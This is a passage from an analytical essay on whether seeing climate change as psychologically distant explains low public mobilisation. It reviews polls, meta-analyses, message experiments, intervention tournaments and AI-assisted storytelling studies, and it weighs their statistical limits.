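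Worry about climate change can also fall. *Alone together* (2026), Lloyd's Register Foundation's report on a worldwide poll about risk, found that the share of people in high-income countries who called climate change a "very serious threat" to their country fell below half in 2025 for the first time. In eight of these countries, including the United Kingdom, Spain and Canada, the share had dropped by at least 10 percentage points in two years. War and the cost of living are plausible reasons, but the poll cannot separate their effects from those of changes in politics or the news. Bruegel (2025), an economic research institute in Brussels, points out that Europeans may rank climate change lower as a priority while their views on it stay much the same.

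Limited attention may help explain why climate change has low salience even though many people worry about it. A local hearing has an advantage in attracting attention because it takes place on one evening and will not be repeated. It is harder to tell from the pandemic whether competing crises reduce climate protest, because lockdowns stopped people from gathering for any cause.

### Misjudging other people

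People may also hold back because they think they are almost alone in caring. In 2024, the economists Peter Andre, Armin Falk and colleagues published the largest survey on this. Interviewers asked almost 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 69% said yes. On average, people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would, and the average guess was too low in every country. Even more people, 86%, said that people in their country should try to fight global warming, and 89% wanted their government to do more.

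For each additional percentage point in the share of others they thought were willing to contribute, people were 0.46 percentage points more likely to say they would contribute themselves. *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with real donations in the United States, where beliefs about social norms were about as good as moral values at predicting how much people gave.

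This seems to contradict the German strike experiment, in which expecting more of others made people less likely to turn up. Both findings could be true, since a person might want to pay a fair share if everyone else does but feel that a large rally can manage without them. Alternatively, expectations may have little effect on willingness to pay, and generous people may assume that others are generous too. The strike experiment is more relevant to mobilisation because it changed expectations at random and measured protest.

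#### How large is the mistake?

In 2025, Lloyd's Register Foundation found that 51% of Americans called climate change a very serious threat, but only 10% thought that most other Americans would say so. The question exaggerates the error because it asked respondents what most people think instead of asking them to estimate a percentage. Someone who guessed that 45% of Americans see a very serious threat would be off by only 6 points but would still have to give a wrong answer. In France, where 49% saw a very serious threat, people who thought that most others did not were correct.

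The two global surveys also differ on where people misjudge each other most. Lloyd's Register Foundation found the gap mainly in rich countries, whereas Andre and Falk's team found it was larger in poor ones. Both findings could be right, because the foundation asked how serious the threat is and Andre and Falk's team asked whether people would pay.

The "actual" level of support also depends on the survey. In *Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues asked 1,599 German politicians or their offices to estimate how many people would give 1% of their income. The estimates were 29 percentage points below the figure from a new online survey and 56 points below the German figure from the 2024 global study, so the two surveys differed by about 27 points. By either measure, politicians underestimated support more than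 the public did, which could make them slower to respond to campaigns.

People may also be bad at estimating percentages in general. The University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published* describes research from 2026 in which Kevin Tiede and colleagues ran five studies with more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. Participants tended to guess towards the middle, so they underestimated large majorities and overestimated small minorities. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, gives the figures from one of the studies, which asked people to donate 1% of their income to the conservation charity WWF:

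| | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would donate | 37% | 34% |
| Did donate when given the chance | 4% | 23% |

People in this study judged others' good intentions almost correctly but greatly overestimated what others did. The Germans in the strike experiment also overestimated turnout, expecting 25% to attend when 11% did. People who think many others are already active may see less need to join in.

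#### Does correcting the mistake help?

An earlier study by Falk and colleagues found that correcting people's beliefs about others could raise their willingness to act, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *You're probably underestimating the willingness of your fellow citizens to act* (2024). Later results have been weaker. In two of Tiede's studies, some participants learned that 68% of people were willing to give 1% of their income. They were more willing to say they would donate, but did not donate more. Telling people that only 4% had donated did not change donations either.

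The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change* reports a similar result from two surveys of the same 2,801 Germans, about two weeks apart. Those who had underestimated public support corrected their view when they saw the real figures, and still remembered the correction two weeks later. But the correction did not change which policies they favoured or what they intended to do themselves.

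These experiments make misjudgement a weak explanation for low mobilisation, although they mostly measured donations and private behaviour rather than protest. Reading a figure may also persuade people less than seeing a crowd. Madalina Vlasceanu, who worked on the megastudy of 17 messages, told Milligan that people may need to experience wide support for themselves instead of just hearing about it. Residents in a packed town hall have that experience, but none of these studies tested a setting like that.

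## Surveys: whether people see climate change as distant, and whether those who do act less

Decades of polls on when and where people expect climate change to do harm can test the first of the four claims, that people see far-off global risks as distant. Van Valkengoed and colleagues examined 27 polls, including some from China, the United States, Britain, Australia and the European Union. They found that most people think climate change is happening now and nearby, according to UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'*. Even in 1997, 48% of Americans told Gallup that global warming was already happening, Grist reports.

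### What people say about time and place

In 2019 a poll asked 150,000 people in 142 countries whether climate change was a threat to people in their country in the next 20 years. Nearly 70% said it was, including 41% who called the threat very serious. When Lloyd's Register Foundation asked 143,000 people the same question in 2025, 75% saw a threat, the highest share so far. The share answering "very serious" had hardly changed, at 40%, but "somewhat serious" had risen from 28% to 35% and "don't know" had fallen from 18% to 11%. China accounts for much of the increase, and interviews there had moved online by 2023, so the change of method may explain part of it.

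The question has no option for people who expect climate change to become a threat only more than 20 years from now. They would have to answer "not a threat at all", but only 13% did so in 2025, and some of them presumably think it will never cause harm.

In 2026, Gallup asked Americans when the effects of climate change would begin and whether these would threaten their own way of life (*Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S*). Kennedy and Pula (2026) asked about harm today in a Pew Research Center report, *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change*, as did the Yale and George Mason centres in their spring 2026 survey.

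| What Americans said in March and April 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| The effects of global warming have already begun (Gallup) | 61% |
| Global warming is harming people in the United States right now (Yale and George Mason) | 47% |
| Climate change is harming people in the United States a great deal or quite a bit (Kennedy and Pula) | 46% |
| I have personally experienced the effects of global warming (Yale and George Mason) | 46% |
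| Global warming will threaten me or my way of life in my lifetime (Gallup) | 45% |

A clear majority of Americans think that climate change has started, but slightly less than half think it is hurting people in the US or that it will threaten them personally. In 1997, only 25% thought it would threaten them personally. YouGov (2026) found in February that nearly half of Americans expected to see catastrophic effects in their lifetimes.

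The other answers to Gallup's question about timing were that the effects of climate change would begin within the respondent's lifetime (10%), later (12%) or never (14%). So only about one American in eight accepted that climate change would have effects but expected them to begin after their own lifetime.

Too few people see climate change as distant for this to explain why most people stay out of climate campaigns. Even if the 2% of voters who are in a campaign all think the effects of climate change have begun, they make up only about 3% of the people who think so.

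### A threat to others more than to oneself

People do see climate change as relatively distant, in that more of them expect it to harm future generations or people in other countries than to harm themselves. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 68% expected at least moderate harm to future generations, 62% to people in developing countries, 58% to Americans, 51% to their own community, 49% to their family and 45% to themselves.

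Spence and colleagues describe a similar pattern, known as "spatial optimism", in how people see environmental damage in general. They cite work by the psychologist David Uzzell from 2000 and an 18-country study that Robert Gifford, Uzzell and others published in 2009. According to *Climate change risk perceptions and the problem of scale* (Tvinnereim, Lægreid and colleagues, 2020), the evidence that this optimism extends to climate change was mixed, and the studies' methods often failed to rule out other explanations.

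A newer and much larger synthesis, Bergquist, Sandlund and Bjälkebring's *Meta-analytical evidence of a self–other discrepancy in climate change-related risk perceptions*, combined 83 results from 70,337 people in 17 countries. In 81 of the 83, people rated their own risk from climate change as lower than other people's. The average difference was medium-sized (d = −0.54). The two exceptions were studies of farmers in China and South Korea whom climate change had already affected, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Most people believe climate change primarily affects others*.

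Bergquist and colleagues call this a widespread misperception, but their data do not include anyone's actual risk, and many of these people may be right. Someone in Sweden probably does face less danger than the average person worldwide. Lloyd's Register Foundation cites an estimate that losses from climate change are already about five times as high in low-income countries as in high-income ones. The perceived gap in risk was larger in Europe than in high-risk regions such as Asia, and smaller when people compared themselves with neighbours, as one would expect if their judgements were partly correct.

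Most people in a country can be right that their risk is below the national average. Suppose 10 of 100 households live on a flood plain and have a 20% chance of flooding, while the other 90 have a 1% chance. The average risk is 2.9%, so 90 households have a below-average risk.

Polls may also make climate change look closer than it feels from day to day, because the questions bring up the respondent's own country or lifetime. *A systematic review of the psychological distance of climate change* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2022) describes studies that let people respond more freely. When 46 German and 46 Taiwanese students each wrote ten statements about climate change, distance came up often, especially in space. In Australian workshops, 52 people who sorted pictures linked climate change most strongly with distant and abstract images, although pictures of local events stirred stronger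 feelings. These groups were small and mostly not representative, so they are weak evidence about the public. But a person can tell a pollster that climate change has begun and still think first of distant examples, such as polar bears.

### How a British survey came to stand for the opposite of its findings

Researchers often cite the 2012 paper by Spence and colleagues as evidence that people see climate change as distant. On most of their questions, the British public tended to see it as near:

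| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| My local area is likely to be affected by climate change | 52.6% | 30% |
| Climate change is likely to have a big impact on people like me | 44.6% | 32.3% |
| Climate change will mostly affect areas that are far away from here | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Climate change will mostly affect developing countries | 45.8% | 36.1% |

In addition, 41% said that Britain was already feeling the effects, and very few thought the effects were more than 50 years away. Only the last statement in the table drew answers suggesting that people see climate change as distant. The results on likelihood were mixed. About a quarter of people were unsure whether climate change was happening, but 70% were uncertain what its effects would be.

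The paper's opening pages probably explain much of the confusion. They cite earlier work describing climate change as psychologically distant for many people, and the abstract begins with previous research that reached the same conclusion. Anyone who reads only that far will see the idea that Spence and colleagues set out to examine, but not what they found. The University of Nottingham then announced the study under a headline about bringing the message "closer to home", although the researchers also recommended telling people about the global effects.

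By 2023 other works had cited the paper more than 1,300 times, and van Valkengoed told Grist that they often cited it as if it had found the opposite. *Whose house is on fire*, by Seger, Burkardt and colleagues, still cites it to support the claim that people perceive climate change as distant and abstract. Official guides to climate communication repeat the idea too, and van Valkengoed and colleagues found that only 6% of the guides that recommend stressing local effects mentioned the lack of solid evidence for doing so.

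### Whether people who see it as distant do less

The minority who see climate change as distant may still do less about it, which is the second claim. *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 correlational studies with 36,305 people in total. The average correlation between perceived distance and climate action was −0.24, so people who saw climate change as more distant tended to do less. Checks for unpublished studies did not change this conclusion.

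Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other:

(−0.24)² = 0.0576, or about 6%

Differences in how distant climate change feels thus account for about 6% of the variation in how much people do about it. The rest reflects other factors, including measurement error. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people who feel closer to climate change than the typical person also do more about it than the typical person.

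Van Valkengoed and colleagues had concluded from much the same literature that there was "no consistent evidence" that distance hinders action, as Lab Manager reports. An earlier review of 19 studies by Maiella and colleagues (2020), *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, also found mixed results, but concluded that people were generally more willing to act when climate change seemed close. Small sample sizes help reconcile these conclusions. A survey of 80 people would miss a true correlation of −0.24 more than 40% of the time, so small studies will look inconsistent even if the relationship is the same in all of them. The relationship probably does vary, though. Langlais and colleagues found that results differed a great deal between studies, and neither the year of the data nor how vulnerable people were to climate change explained the variation.

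The correlation was stronger for mitigation (limiting climate change) than for adaptation (preparing for its effects). This would be surprising if people acted because feeling close to climate change made them feel in danger, since someone who expects floods in her street can protect herself by buying flood barriers but hardly at all by cutting her own emissions. A likelier explanation is that people who feel close to climate change often have green values and would favour cutting emissions anyway.

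The 25 correlational surveys that Keller and colleagues list also mainly measured intentions to live more sustainably, support for policies, green purchases and changes in farming, rather than mobilisation. How much people have to give up seems to matter too. In one survey of more than 9,000 Germans and Americans, those who saw climate change as already serious were more supportive of climate policy in general, but not of policies that would make them change what they eat or drive. Joining a campaign also requires people to give something up, so the average of −0.24 may not apply to it.

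### Concern may come first

The correlation of −0.24 could also arise even if distance does not reduce action. People who already worry about the climate may read more about it and attribute a hot summer to global warming, and so tell an interviewer that Britain is already feeling the effects. The same worry may also lead them to write to their representatives.

This alone could produce the whole correlation. Suppose that concern has a correlation of 0.6 with closeness and 0.4 with action, and that closeness has no influence on action at all. Closeness and action would still be correlated:

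0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

These two figures are invented, but concern and closeness were linked at least that strongly in the British survey. The various aspects of distance together accounted for about 54% of the variation in concern, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. When Spence and colleagues took concern into account, the relationship between distance and readiness to save energy shrank by about three-quarters, from −0.573 to −0.140. They interpret this as distance lowering concern, and lower concern reducing readiness to act. The results fit equally well if concern comes first and affects both how distant climate change seems and how ready people are to act. Spence and colleagues partly acknowledge this by warning that their data cannot identify causes.

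Party differences are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. In March 2026, 82% of Democrats but only 28% of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun, and 36% of Republicans said they never would. Kennedy and Pula found a similar gap, with 68% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans saying that climate change is doing substantial harm to Americans today. Differences in exposure to floods or heat are very unlikely to explain such large gaps within one country. Party loyalty seems to influence how close people say climate change is, and it also influences which policies they support.

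Taking action might also make climate change feel closer. Kris De Meyer, a neuroscientist at King's College London, told Grist that people often adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Someone who goes to a climate march with a friend may afterwards start to see the effects of climate change nearby. Experiments can distinguish between these possibilities, and those that tried to make climate change feel closer have had very little effect on action.

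### When harm to distant people goes with more action

Some surveys found the opposite of what the distance explanation predicts. In the British survey, people who thought climate change would mostly affect developing countries were more willing to save energy than others who gave similar answers about its timing, location and certainty. The relationship remained after Spence and colleagues controlled for how concerned people were.

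In surveys summarised by Keller and colleagues, 612 people in Britain and 309 in Switzerland answered questions about droughts and other dangers twice, once for where they lived and once for the world. Support for climate policy was linked especially to the perceived danger to the world. Maiella and colleagues describe a survey of 162 Californian farmers in which concern about the global climate was linked to cutting emissions, and concern about local water and heat to adaptation. Local concern may therefore lead people to protect themselves from climate change without doing anything to limit it.

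One explanation is that people want to help those who will suffer most. In a small Canadian study, 25 people divided climate funds between countries. Some gave more to countries they felt close to, while others gave more to the furthest one because it seemed more vulnerable. Distance can lead people to give less if they see those far away as unlike themselves, or more if they see them as in greater need.

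These results are weaker evidence against the distance explanation than they seem. A person who rates worldwide droughts as severe may take climate change more seriously without thinking of it as far away. The question on developing countries comes closer to measuring distance, because respondents who agree with it are saying that climate change will "mostly" affect those countries. But they may also differ from other respondents in how much they know about climate change or care about fairness.

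### Distance or doubt

Surveys measure distance in different ways. Keller and colleagues found that more than half of the 25 correlational studies averaged several dimensions of distance into one score, but the questions used differed widely. Some questions specified a number of years, while others referred to the "distant future". Some compared the respondent's area with faraway countries, and others compared it with the whole world, which includes the respondent.

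A single word in a question can also change the score. A survey of Swiss pupils asked whether climate change was "mostly affecting the area where I live". Because of the word "mostly", a pupil who expects serious harm both in her village and in Bangladesh should disagree. She is then scored as seeing climate change as distant, even though she sees the danger as close.

The bigger problem is that many distance scales include doubt about whether climate change is real. A survey of 350 Iranian farmers measured distance partly with the statement "It seems that there is no climate change". In the British survey, four of the nine items in the combined distance scale measured scepticism about whether humans cause climate change, whether it is happening, whether people exaggerate it and whether scientists agree. Including people who doubt climate change makes distance look like a stronger barrier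 to action than it is among those who accept that climate change is real.

In an exploratory analysis, Langlais and colleagues found that the strength of the correlation depended on which scale and which dimensions researchers used. Random error in the answers has an effect in the other direction, making the correlation look weaker than it is. If the measures of distance and action each had a reliability of 0.75, where 1 means no random error, an observed correlation of −0.24 would imply a true one of −0.32, and the variation they share would rise from 6% to 10%. It is not known how far the two problems cancel out.

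Researchers can separate doubt from distance by first asking whether people think climate change exists. The four-country survey in *Emotional reactions to climate change* excluded people who had said there was no such thing as climate change from its questions on place and on people like oneself. But it asked everyone when their country would start to feel the effects, and the most distant answer was "never", so on that question people who deny climate change still count as seeing it as furthest away.

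## Experiments that make climate change feel closer

Unlike surveys, experiments can show whether feeling close to climate change makes people act. Researchers randomly assign people to read about either a nearby harm or a distant one, so the two groups start out with similar politics, values and levels of concern. If the group that read about the nearby harm then does more, the message is very probably the reason.

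A typical experiment presents the same kind of harm in two versions and changes only where, when or to whom it happens. Some people in Manchester, for example, might read that heavier rain will flood homes in the north of England within ten years, while others read that it will flood homes in Bangladesh after 2080. Everyone then rates how distant climate change feels and says which policies they support and what they plan to do. UNSW describes one such study, in which people watched videos about either local or distant effects. The two groups did not differ in what they intended to do.

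A message meant to make climate change feel closer has to succeed at that, and the feeling then has to make people do more. When an experiment finds no effect on action, either step may have failed. If only the first step failed, a better message might still work.

### The pooled results

In their 2023 review, van Valkengoed and colleagues found 30 experiments that had tried to reduce distance. According to Lab Manager's *Most People Feel ‘Psychologically Close’ to Climate Change*, 25 of them did not show that this increased climate action. This count is crude because a small study that could hardly have detected an effect counts as much as a large one. If reducing distance never had any effect, chance would still produce about one positive result in 30 at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The five positive results could mean that reducing distance works in some circumstances,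 or that studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

Besides the surveys, the 2026 meta-analysis by Langlais and colleagues pooled 34 experiments with 57,855 people. Trying to make climate change feel closer had an average effect of r = 0.03, and checks for unpublished studies did not change this. The correlation in the surveys was eight times as strong, at −0.24.

An r of 0.03 is equivalent to a d of about 0.06, so the average person who received the "near" message would be readier to act than about 52% of the comparison group. An experiment would need about 8,700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, but these 34 experiments had 1,700 on average. Most of them would therefore have failed to detect the effect even if it had been present in all of them.

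An effect of this size would raise the share of people who join a campaign only from 2% to about 2.3%, even if it lasted and changed their real readiness to join. Most of these experiments measured what people said shortly after reading something, and such effects often fade.

### Weak messages or a weak cause

The contrast between −0.24 and 0.03 seems to prove that distance has almost no influence on action. That does not quite follow, because a message can only work through distance as far as it changes distance:

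effect of the message on action = effect of the message on closeness × effect of closeness on action

Suppose the whole survey correlation were causal, so that feeling one standard deviation closer to climate change raised action by 0.24 standard deviations. A message that made climate change feel a quarter of a standard deviation closer would then raise action by 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06 standard deviations, the average that the experiments found. The pooled result could equally mean that the messages did little to make climate change feel closer or that feeling closer does little to increase action.

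Langlais and colleagues lean towards the first possibility and recommend better ways of reducing distance. In their data, experiments that changed several dimensions at once, such as time and place, had larger effects than those that changed only one. An exploratory analysis also suggested that under the best conditions the effect on personal intentions could exceed r = 0.10. They want campaigners to combine messages about closeness with help in acting on intentions, since people often fail to do what they plan.

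An r of 0.10 is still small by convention, and it applies to intentions rather than behaviour. Researchers who look for the most favourable conditions after seeing the data also tend to find larger effects than later studies do.

Results varied moderately to strongly between experiments, so the average may also hide opposite effects on different people. This could happen if, as Brügger and colleagues found, a near focus makes people rely more on fear and less on scepticism. *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* (2025) reports two experiments on a similar idea, that the effect of information about nearby impacts depends on people's values.

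### Messages that do not change how distant it feels

A single experiment can show which of the two steps failed if the researchers measured felt distance after the message. *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?* (Seger, Burkardt and colleagues, 2026) tested messages that presented climate change as closer in time and as affecting people more like the reader. The messages did not consistently make climate change feel closer, so the first step was unreliable.

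One likely reason is that many people already see climate change as close. Most Americans believe it has begun, so they learn little from a message saying that it has. Those who do not believe this often doubt climate change altogether, and a few paragraphs about a local heatwave are unlikely to persuade them.

Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues (2024), in *“Going the distance”?*, told 349 French students about either immediate or distant consequences of climate change, and asked some of them to relate these consequences to their own experiences. Reading about immediate consequences made climate change feel closer only to students who made this link. These students also saw climate change as a greater risk, reacted more emotionally and were more engaged in limiting it. These changes were associated with the reduction in perceived distance.

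This is the best evidence in favour of a stronger method, because both steps seem to have worked. But it came from one sample of students, with fewer than 90 in each of the four groups if the groups were equal. A comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.4 or more. Asking students to recall their own experience, such as sitting in a sweltering exam room, also reminds them of being uncomfortable, which could increase engagement whether or not climate change seems nearer.

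#### Letters from one's own child

A much more personal message had less success. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) recruited American parents whose youngest child was 15 or under. Each parent received two descriptions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done little. The control group read them as a formal report. For a second group, GPT-4 turned the same material into letters from someone living in 2050. A third group gave their child's name, age, gender and location, chose a picture of the child, and read letters that seemed to come from that child as an adult.

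The letters increased parents' empathy with people living in 2050, by 0.63 points for the stranger's letters and 0.54 for the child's. They had no clear effect on how distant climate change felt, which the researchers measured by asking whether it would mostly affect people the parent did not know and how uncertain its effects were. Support for a package of climate policies, measured on a seven-point scale, was 0.01 points lower among parents who read the stranger's letters than in the control group, and 0.05 points lower among those who read their child's. The margin of error makes a benefit of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Parents could also give a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who did so was 3 to 4 percentage points higher among letter readers, but chance could easily explain the difference.

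Each additional point of empathy was associated with 0.52 points more support for the policies. If empathy had caused that difference, the stranger's letters, which raised empathy by 0.63 points, should have raised support by about 0.33 points (0.63 × 0.52), but they did not raise it at all. Parents who already favour climate policy may be more inclined to empathise with future people. Alternatively, the letters may have had another effect that cancelled out the gain from empathy. Powdthavee and colleagues found that both kinds of letter made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 and 0.30 points, and that parents who thought it less likely were less supportive. They looked for this only after the main result came out negative, so it needs a separate test.

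The comparison is also flawed because the researchers analysed only the 1,654 parents who opened both descriptions, out of 2,422 who had passed the quality checks. The report group kept 659 parents and the child-letter group only 480, so the dropouts may have left the groups less alike than they were after random assignment.

A University of Geneva team pooled 71 studies with 216,000 participants to compare 15 ways of communicating about climate change. According to Swissinfo's *Emotions beat facts at promoting climate action, says study*, almost all of them helped, and images and emotional stories were more likely to motivate people than scientific evidence was. The result with the letters qualifies this finding, because the letters were emotional stories that moved parents but made them no more supportive than a dry report did.

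### When climate change does feel closer

In other experiments, Jonathon Schuldt, a communication researcher at Cornell University, found that it is possible to make faraway effects of climate change feel closer to Americans. ENN's *So close yet so far* reports that this did not automatically increase their support for climate policies. A stronger message of the same kind might not help, because the effects already felt closer.

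The kind of distance that changes may matter more than the total change. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences* describes a conjoint experiment in which 700 Republicans judged descriptions of natural disasters. The details varied at random, so researchers could work out the effect of each one separately. Respondents were 2 to 5 percentage points more favourable to climate action when a disaster struck people in a group they belonged to. The disaster's physical distance, timing and likelihood generally made no significant difference.

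This gives limited support to the idea that social closeness matters, but again it is hard to tell whether people respond to a disaster in their own group because it seems nearer or because they care more about the victims. The distinction may not matter to a campaigner, but it matters for the distance explanation, which would also predict some effect of place and time.

The clearest positive result for a political act comes from Sparks's *Climate Change in Your Backyard*. Californians who were shown messages stressing how near climate change was in time and place wrote 11% more messages to policymakers than those who received a placebo message. Writing to a policymaker takes some effort and is much closer to mobilisation than agreeing with a policy.

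The placebo limits what this shows about distance, though. Reading about climate change, even only in Bangladesh, may lead people to write more about it than reading about something else would. To isolate the effect of nearness, researchers have to compare a message about nearby impacts with one about distant impacts. Langlais and colleagues also list the choice of comparison among the unresolved problems in this research.

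### Tournaments of messages

Results from separate experiments are hard to compare because the experiments use different texts, audiences and measures. An intervention tournament, or megastudy, tests many messages at once against the same control group and with the same measures. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published the largest one on climate change in 2024, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), they tested 11 treatments on four outcomes: belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share information on social media, and an effortful task.

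In the task, participants proofread sets of numbers, and their work earned donations for planting trees. This is more demanding than ticking a box, because people have to spend time on something dull for the sake of the climate.

One of the 11 treatments was designed to reduce distance directly, by giving people examples of recent disasters in their own country and asking them to write about the effects on their community. It strengthened belief in climate change by 2.3%, more than any other treatment. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%, and provoking negative emotions increased sharing the most, by 12.1%. No treatment increased the amount of proofreading, and several reduced it.

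Making climate change feel closer slightly strengthened people's belief in it but did not make them work harder for the trees. Some of the treatments that increased sharing the most also reduced the effort people put in for the trees, so a message that people are keen to share may not get them to do anything else.

*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) reports a second tournament, which tested 17 treatments on 7,624 American adults. Its main outcomes were intentions to act, intentions to share news articles and petitions, and how much people thought various actions would help. The table compares the leading treatments in the two tournaments.

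| Outcome | 63 countries, 11 treatments | United States, 17 treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Writing about nearby effects | Not a main outcome |
| Policy support | Letter to a future generation | Not a main outcome |
| Sharing news or information | Provoking negative emotions | Writing why headlines matter to people one knows |
| Action | None raised the effortful task | Imagining oneself in a preventable bad future (intentions only) |

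In the American tournament, intentions to act increased most among people who imagined themselves suffering in a future that climate action could have prevented. The increase was nearly as large among people who wrote a letter to a child they were close to, for the child to read as an adult, and smaller among those who imagined a fictional character in the same bad future. The first two treatments raised intentions to take collective action, such as volunteering, as well as intentions to eat or travel differently.

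Sharing increased most when participants wrote short comments on why news about climate change mattered to people they knew. Explaining why it mattered to themselves was nearly as effective. Both exercises made climate news seem more relevant. The letter to a child was also among the most effective treatments at getting people to say they would pass on petitions.

None of the treatments built around imagining the future made climate change seem closer in time, place or social terms, although the researchers had expected them to. Imagining themselves in a bad future made people angrier, more afraid and more aware of the risk. The letter also made people angrier, but it made them more hopeful, determined and confident that they could do something. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that reducing distance may not be necessary for motivating action.

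A defender of the distance explanation could reply that the scales didn't measure the relevant kind of closeness. Someone can vividly picture her own kitchen under water without changing her answer about when climate change will affect the country. This objection is reasonable, but it shifts the explanation from how far away people believe a danger is to whether it seems relevant to their own lives and families.

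The tournaments' results on action also differ partly because they measured different things. The American participants rated how often they would do things such as donate, volunteer or eat vegan meals in future, from "a lot less" to "a lot more". Stating such a plan takes little effort, whereas participants in the 63-country study had to do the work on the spot, and there no treatment helped.

### The As-If Machine

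*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest recent test of making risks feel closer, though it concerns two risks other than climate change. It describes an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life under some future event. The user answers questions about their circumstances, the system writes an opening scene that fits the answers, and the user continues it. Whenever the user pauses mid-sentence, the system suggests a few words, which the user can accept or ignore. Across two experiments, participants accepted about 17% of the suggestions, so they wrote most of the text themselves.

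The first experiment, on science funding, had 1,007 American participants. One group wrote for about six minutes about needing a specialist doctor and having to wait 14 months because the government had cut grants for training specialists. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts an ordinary day. Each experiment also had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story on the same issue, about a girl cured of cancer by immunotherapy or about the everyday consequences of a satellite attack. The other used the same system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

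The table gives the effects in standard deviations, so they can be read like values of d.

| Effect of co-writing | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

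Co-writing made both risks feel closer than even a professionally written story did, by more than a third of a standard deviation. The average co-writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the story. People who disliked AI responded about as much as those who liked it.

However, the way these experiments measured closeness made success more likely. Participants answered questions about whether the issue felt relevant to their lives and whether they could imagine its effects on themselves, after spending several minutes imagining those effects. By contrast, the parents in the letter experiment answered questions about how certain the effects were and whether they would fall mostly on strangers. It is probably easier to change whether a person can picture a danger than what they believe about it.

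#### Why equal closeness persuaded unequally

Co-writing made the two risks feel closer by nearly the same amount. Compared with the expert stories, however, it changed attitudes to satellite security more than three times as much as attitudes to science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues favour the explanation that people had already made up their minds about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the preceding two years. Among people who had not used the system to write about the issue, political ideology explained 3.9% of the differences in attitudes to science funding and 0.7% of those in attitudes to satellite security. Participants in the first experiment were also about twice as likely to mention their earlier views in their comments.

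Differences within the first experiment support this account. Co-writing improved attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with the expert story among people who knew little about science funding, but had close to no effect among those who knew more. However, the researchers did not randomly assign how settled people's views were, and the less informed may have differed in other ways.

The outcome questions also changed between the experiments. The first experiment used two, one of which asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. Imagining a long wait for a doctor in the future gives people little reason to change their answer about the past. The second used seven questions about importance, spending and political action, all on satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked several alternative explanations, including whether people were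 already at the top of the scale, and found little support for them. Settled views remain a plausible explanation, but they need a direct test because the experiments covered only two topics and used different questions for each.

Something other than closeness may have changed people's attitudes. Ashkinaze and colleagues estimated that, for satellites, less than half of the effect compared with the expert story went along with closeness (0.24 of 0.54 standard deviations). Many participants wrote that they had discovered how much they depend on satellites, often for card and phone payments. Learning this could persuade someone even if an attack seemed no nearer than before.

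Science funding has the reverse problem. Compared with writing about an unrelated topic, the exercise improved attitudes by only 0.10, but its estimated effect through closeness was 0.33. If closeness did cause an improvement of 0.33, something else about the exercise must have lowered support by 0.23. A simpler explanation is that people who already value science may find it easier to see how cuts would affect them, which would make the estimate too high. The researchers could not rule this out because they randomly assigned the writing task, not closeness itself.

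If settled views do limit persuasion, climate change in the United States is more like science funding than satellite security. It has been in the news for decades, and Democrats and Republicans differ greatly over whether it has begun. A good exercise may well make people feel closer to climate change without changing which policies they support.

#### What none of these studies measured

Neither the As-If Machine experiments nor the climate tournaments measured protest. The closest measure in the satellite experiment was whether people said they would vote against a candidate or ballot measure that cut funding for satellite security, or oppose a politician who proposed cuts. Co-writing raised these intentions by a sizeable 0.41 standard deviations compared with the expert story, but participants answered immediately after finishing their stories, and nobody checked later whether they had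 acted. On climate change, far more people say they would act than report having done so.

A vivid personal story may also turn people's attention away from politics. About one in eight substantive complaints about the science-funding exercise were that the writer had focused on a personal predicament and lost sight of funding as a public question. In the satellite experiment, some participants said that their story never explained how better policy could have prevented the attack. Someone who imagines waiting 14 months to see a specialist has a reason to look for another doctor, but may not think of campaigning for research grants.

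## Floods, fires and heat: what direct experience changes

Reading about a flood in one's own county does little to make people act on climate change. Living through one might do more, because the danger is then present, local and certain. Elke Weber, the psychologist who proposed the "finite pool of worry", argued in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) that people respond more strongly to risks they have experienced than to risks described to them. In her view, people protect themselves because they are worried, and statistics rarely worry them much.

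Weber compares parents and doctors. Some parents read that about 1 in 14,000 children has a seizure after the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, and decide not to vaccinate. Doctors know the same figure, but they also remember thousands of vaccinations after which nothing went wrong.

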